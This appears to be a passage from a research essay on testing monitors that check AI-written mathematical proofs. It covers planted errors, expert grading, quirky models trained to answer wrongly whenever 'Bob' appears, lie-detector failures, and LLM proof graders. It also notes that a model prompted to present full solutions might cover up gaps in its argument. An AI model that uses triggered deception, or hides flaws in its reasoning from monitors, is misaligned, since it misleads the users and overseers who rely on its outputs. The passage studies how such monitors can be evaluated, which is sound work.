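The change has to make the proof wrong, which isn't always easy to ensure in prose. Suppose a lemma states that, for positive x and y, x² < y² implies x < y. Deleting "positive" makes the lemma false, since x = 1 and y = −2 give 1 < 4 but 1 > −2. If the rest of the proof applies the lemma only to positive numbers, though, the theorem still holds and any reader could easily fix the lemma. Researchers should therefore label whether a statement is false separately from whether the argument that uses it fails. When the original proof has a Lean version that follows it closely, they can make the same change there and look for a proof that the altered statement is false. Such a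 proof is much better evidence of an error than a failed attempt to prove the altered statement.

A planted error also differs from one that a model leaves in a finished manuscript, because the second kind has already survived the model's own checks. A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model's drafts contain 90 easy errors and 10 subtle ones, and the monitor catches 95% of the easy errors and 20% of the subtle ones:

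| | Easy errors | Subtle errors | Caught by the monitor | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in the same proportions | 90 | 10 | 87.5 | 88% |
| Left after the model's own checks | 4.5 | 10 | 6.3 | 43% |

In the second row, the model has removed 95% of its easy errors and none of the subtle ones. The monitor hasn't changed, but its sensitivity has fallen by half. These numbers are invented, but a drop in sensitivity is hard to avoid if the monitor reads the same kind of model that did the checking. Thezvi reports that much of the effort in the published reasoning went into verification, so the errors left in these manuscripts are likely to be subtle.

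Planting errors is therefore most useful for finding out that a monitor doesn't work, because a monitor that misses a reversed inequality in a short lemma won't find a gap on page 80 of a long proof.

### Asking mathematicians

Expert grading doesn't require a Lean version of the proof, and it applies to the errors that models actually make. The researchers would draw a random sample of proofs and have at least two specialists grade each one independently, without seeing the monitor's scores. The sample should include proofs that the monitor passed, because otherwise the specialists couldn't find the errors it missed.

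Finding the specialists is the hard part. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his area and considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. An expert who can't follow a proof can't give a verdict to compare with the monitor's, but leaving such manuscripts out would restrict the test to well-written ones.

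OpenAI had faced the same difficulty in February with ten research-level problems from First Proof, a challenge set by experts. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described correctness as "hard to establish without expert review", even though the problems' authors already had solutions.

Experts' grading mistakes can make a monitor look less accurate or more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proofs are flawed and the experts catch 80 of them. A perfect monitor would flag all 100 and appear to have raised 20 false alarms, while a monitor trained on similar experts' verdicts might miss the same 20 and appear perfect. When an expert and a monitor disagree, having someone recheck the flagged step without knowing which of them flagged it would settle some cases, but it wouldn't help with flaws that both had missed.

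The graders should also judge validity separately from importance. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists. Five physicists held back the 1,147-page manuscript while they examined it. Peter Woit writes in the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the published assessments of the main part mostly check that the Lean formalization matches the claims in words. He also disputes OpenAI's account of what the material achieves. One part supposedly completes the Standard Model of particle physics, but he points out that it contains no Higgs field. A summary can overstate a proof even when every step is valid, and training a monitor on the validity of steps does not teach it to detect the overstatement.

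### Models trained to give wrong answers

In all three of these tests, someone has to discover or create the error. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues instead trained language models to answer correctly in most contexts but make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They therefore knew when an answer would be wrong and could test whether a probe on the hidden states still found the right one.

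They built twelve datasets and divided the questions by difficulty, so that they could train a probe on easy questions and apply it to hard ones. This imitates the situation in which people can supply labels only for the easy cases. Their measure was the share of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts that the probe recovers. If the model's own answers had an AUROC of 0.95 without Bob and 0.15 with him, a probe that scored 0.75 in Bob's contexts would recover

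(0.75 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 75%.

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap overall and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on. It worked best in the middle layers.

This result was encouraging for its time and is still one of the clearer demonstrations that a probe can generalize from easy labelled cases to harder ones. However, the easy and hard cases were the same kind of question. Later experiments that changed the task, such as those of Azizian and colleagues, found much larger losses in performance. *Liars' Bench* (2025) tested lie detectors on a wider range of false answers, including some from models trained to lie. The detectors systematically missed certain kinds, especially where the transcript alone didn't reveal whether the model had lied.

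One could train a model to write sound proofs in general but insert a false lemma when a certain name appears in the prompt, which would supply as many labelled errors as needed. But to avoid the correct lemma, the model would have to encode it internally, or at least have learned to produce it in other contexts. The model that made the sign error in October may have represented its result as correct. Quirky models test whether a monitor can detect outputs that contradict what the model encodes. A good score wouldn't show that the monitor can detect errors that the model doesn't represent as errors.

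(The prompt in OpenAI's evaluation could have produced a mixture of the two. Thezvi quotes a line telling the model that, even if a problem is open, it should "resolve it and present a full solution". A model with a gap in its argument might then cover it up, and here a probe of Mallen's kind would have something to find.)

### Graders that only read the proof

Language models can already read an informal proof and judge whether it is correct. A monitor has to do better than these graders, which improved quickly during 2025.

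In spring 2025, language models were poor at grading proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), human judges graded models' proofs for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and models grading the same proofs inflated the scores by a factor of up to 20. A few months later, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected more than 5,000 model-written proofs with human grades. The best general model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged about 85% of proofs correctly, compared with about 90% for a human judge. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the corpus did about as well as Gemini.

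*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) used expert grades from 0 to 7 for 435 competition proofs. Its grader, which also received reference solutions and marking schemes, was off by 0.93 points on average. When it chose the best of 16 proofs, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a simple right-or-wrong grader and 4.62 for humans.

These graders used 2025 models, and current ones probably do better. The proofs were also mostly a page or two long, and they were for competition problems with known solutions. An open problem has no reference solution or marking scheme to give the grader. In the Information Age article, the mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about some of OpenAI's results, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile ones as "a serious hallucination". The model may have found a flaw, or it may have rejected the claim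 because it would have seemed impossible a few months earlier. A probe on the same model could be biased in the same way. Testing the grader and the probe on a sound proof and a damaged proof of the same theorem would distinguish between the two explanations.

A monitor with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be a little better than a grader with 85% for both. If 100 of 1,000 proofs are flawed, the grader passes 15 flawed proofs and 765 sound ones, so 1.9% of the proofs it passes are flawed. For the monitor, the figure is 1.2%. Most users would run both and keep only the proofs that pass both. If the two make mistakes independently, 1.5 flawed proofs pass both on average, which is about 0.2% of the proofs kept. If the 10 flawed proofs that the monitor misses are all among the 15 that the grader misses, all 10 pass both, and 1.4% of the proofs kept are flawed.

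The difference between 0.2% and 1.4% depends on how much the errors caught by the monitor overlap with those caught by the text grader. This overlap can't be calculated from their separate accuracies, but where labels exist, it is easy to measure by computing the monitor's sensitivity on only the flawed proofs that a good text grader has passed.
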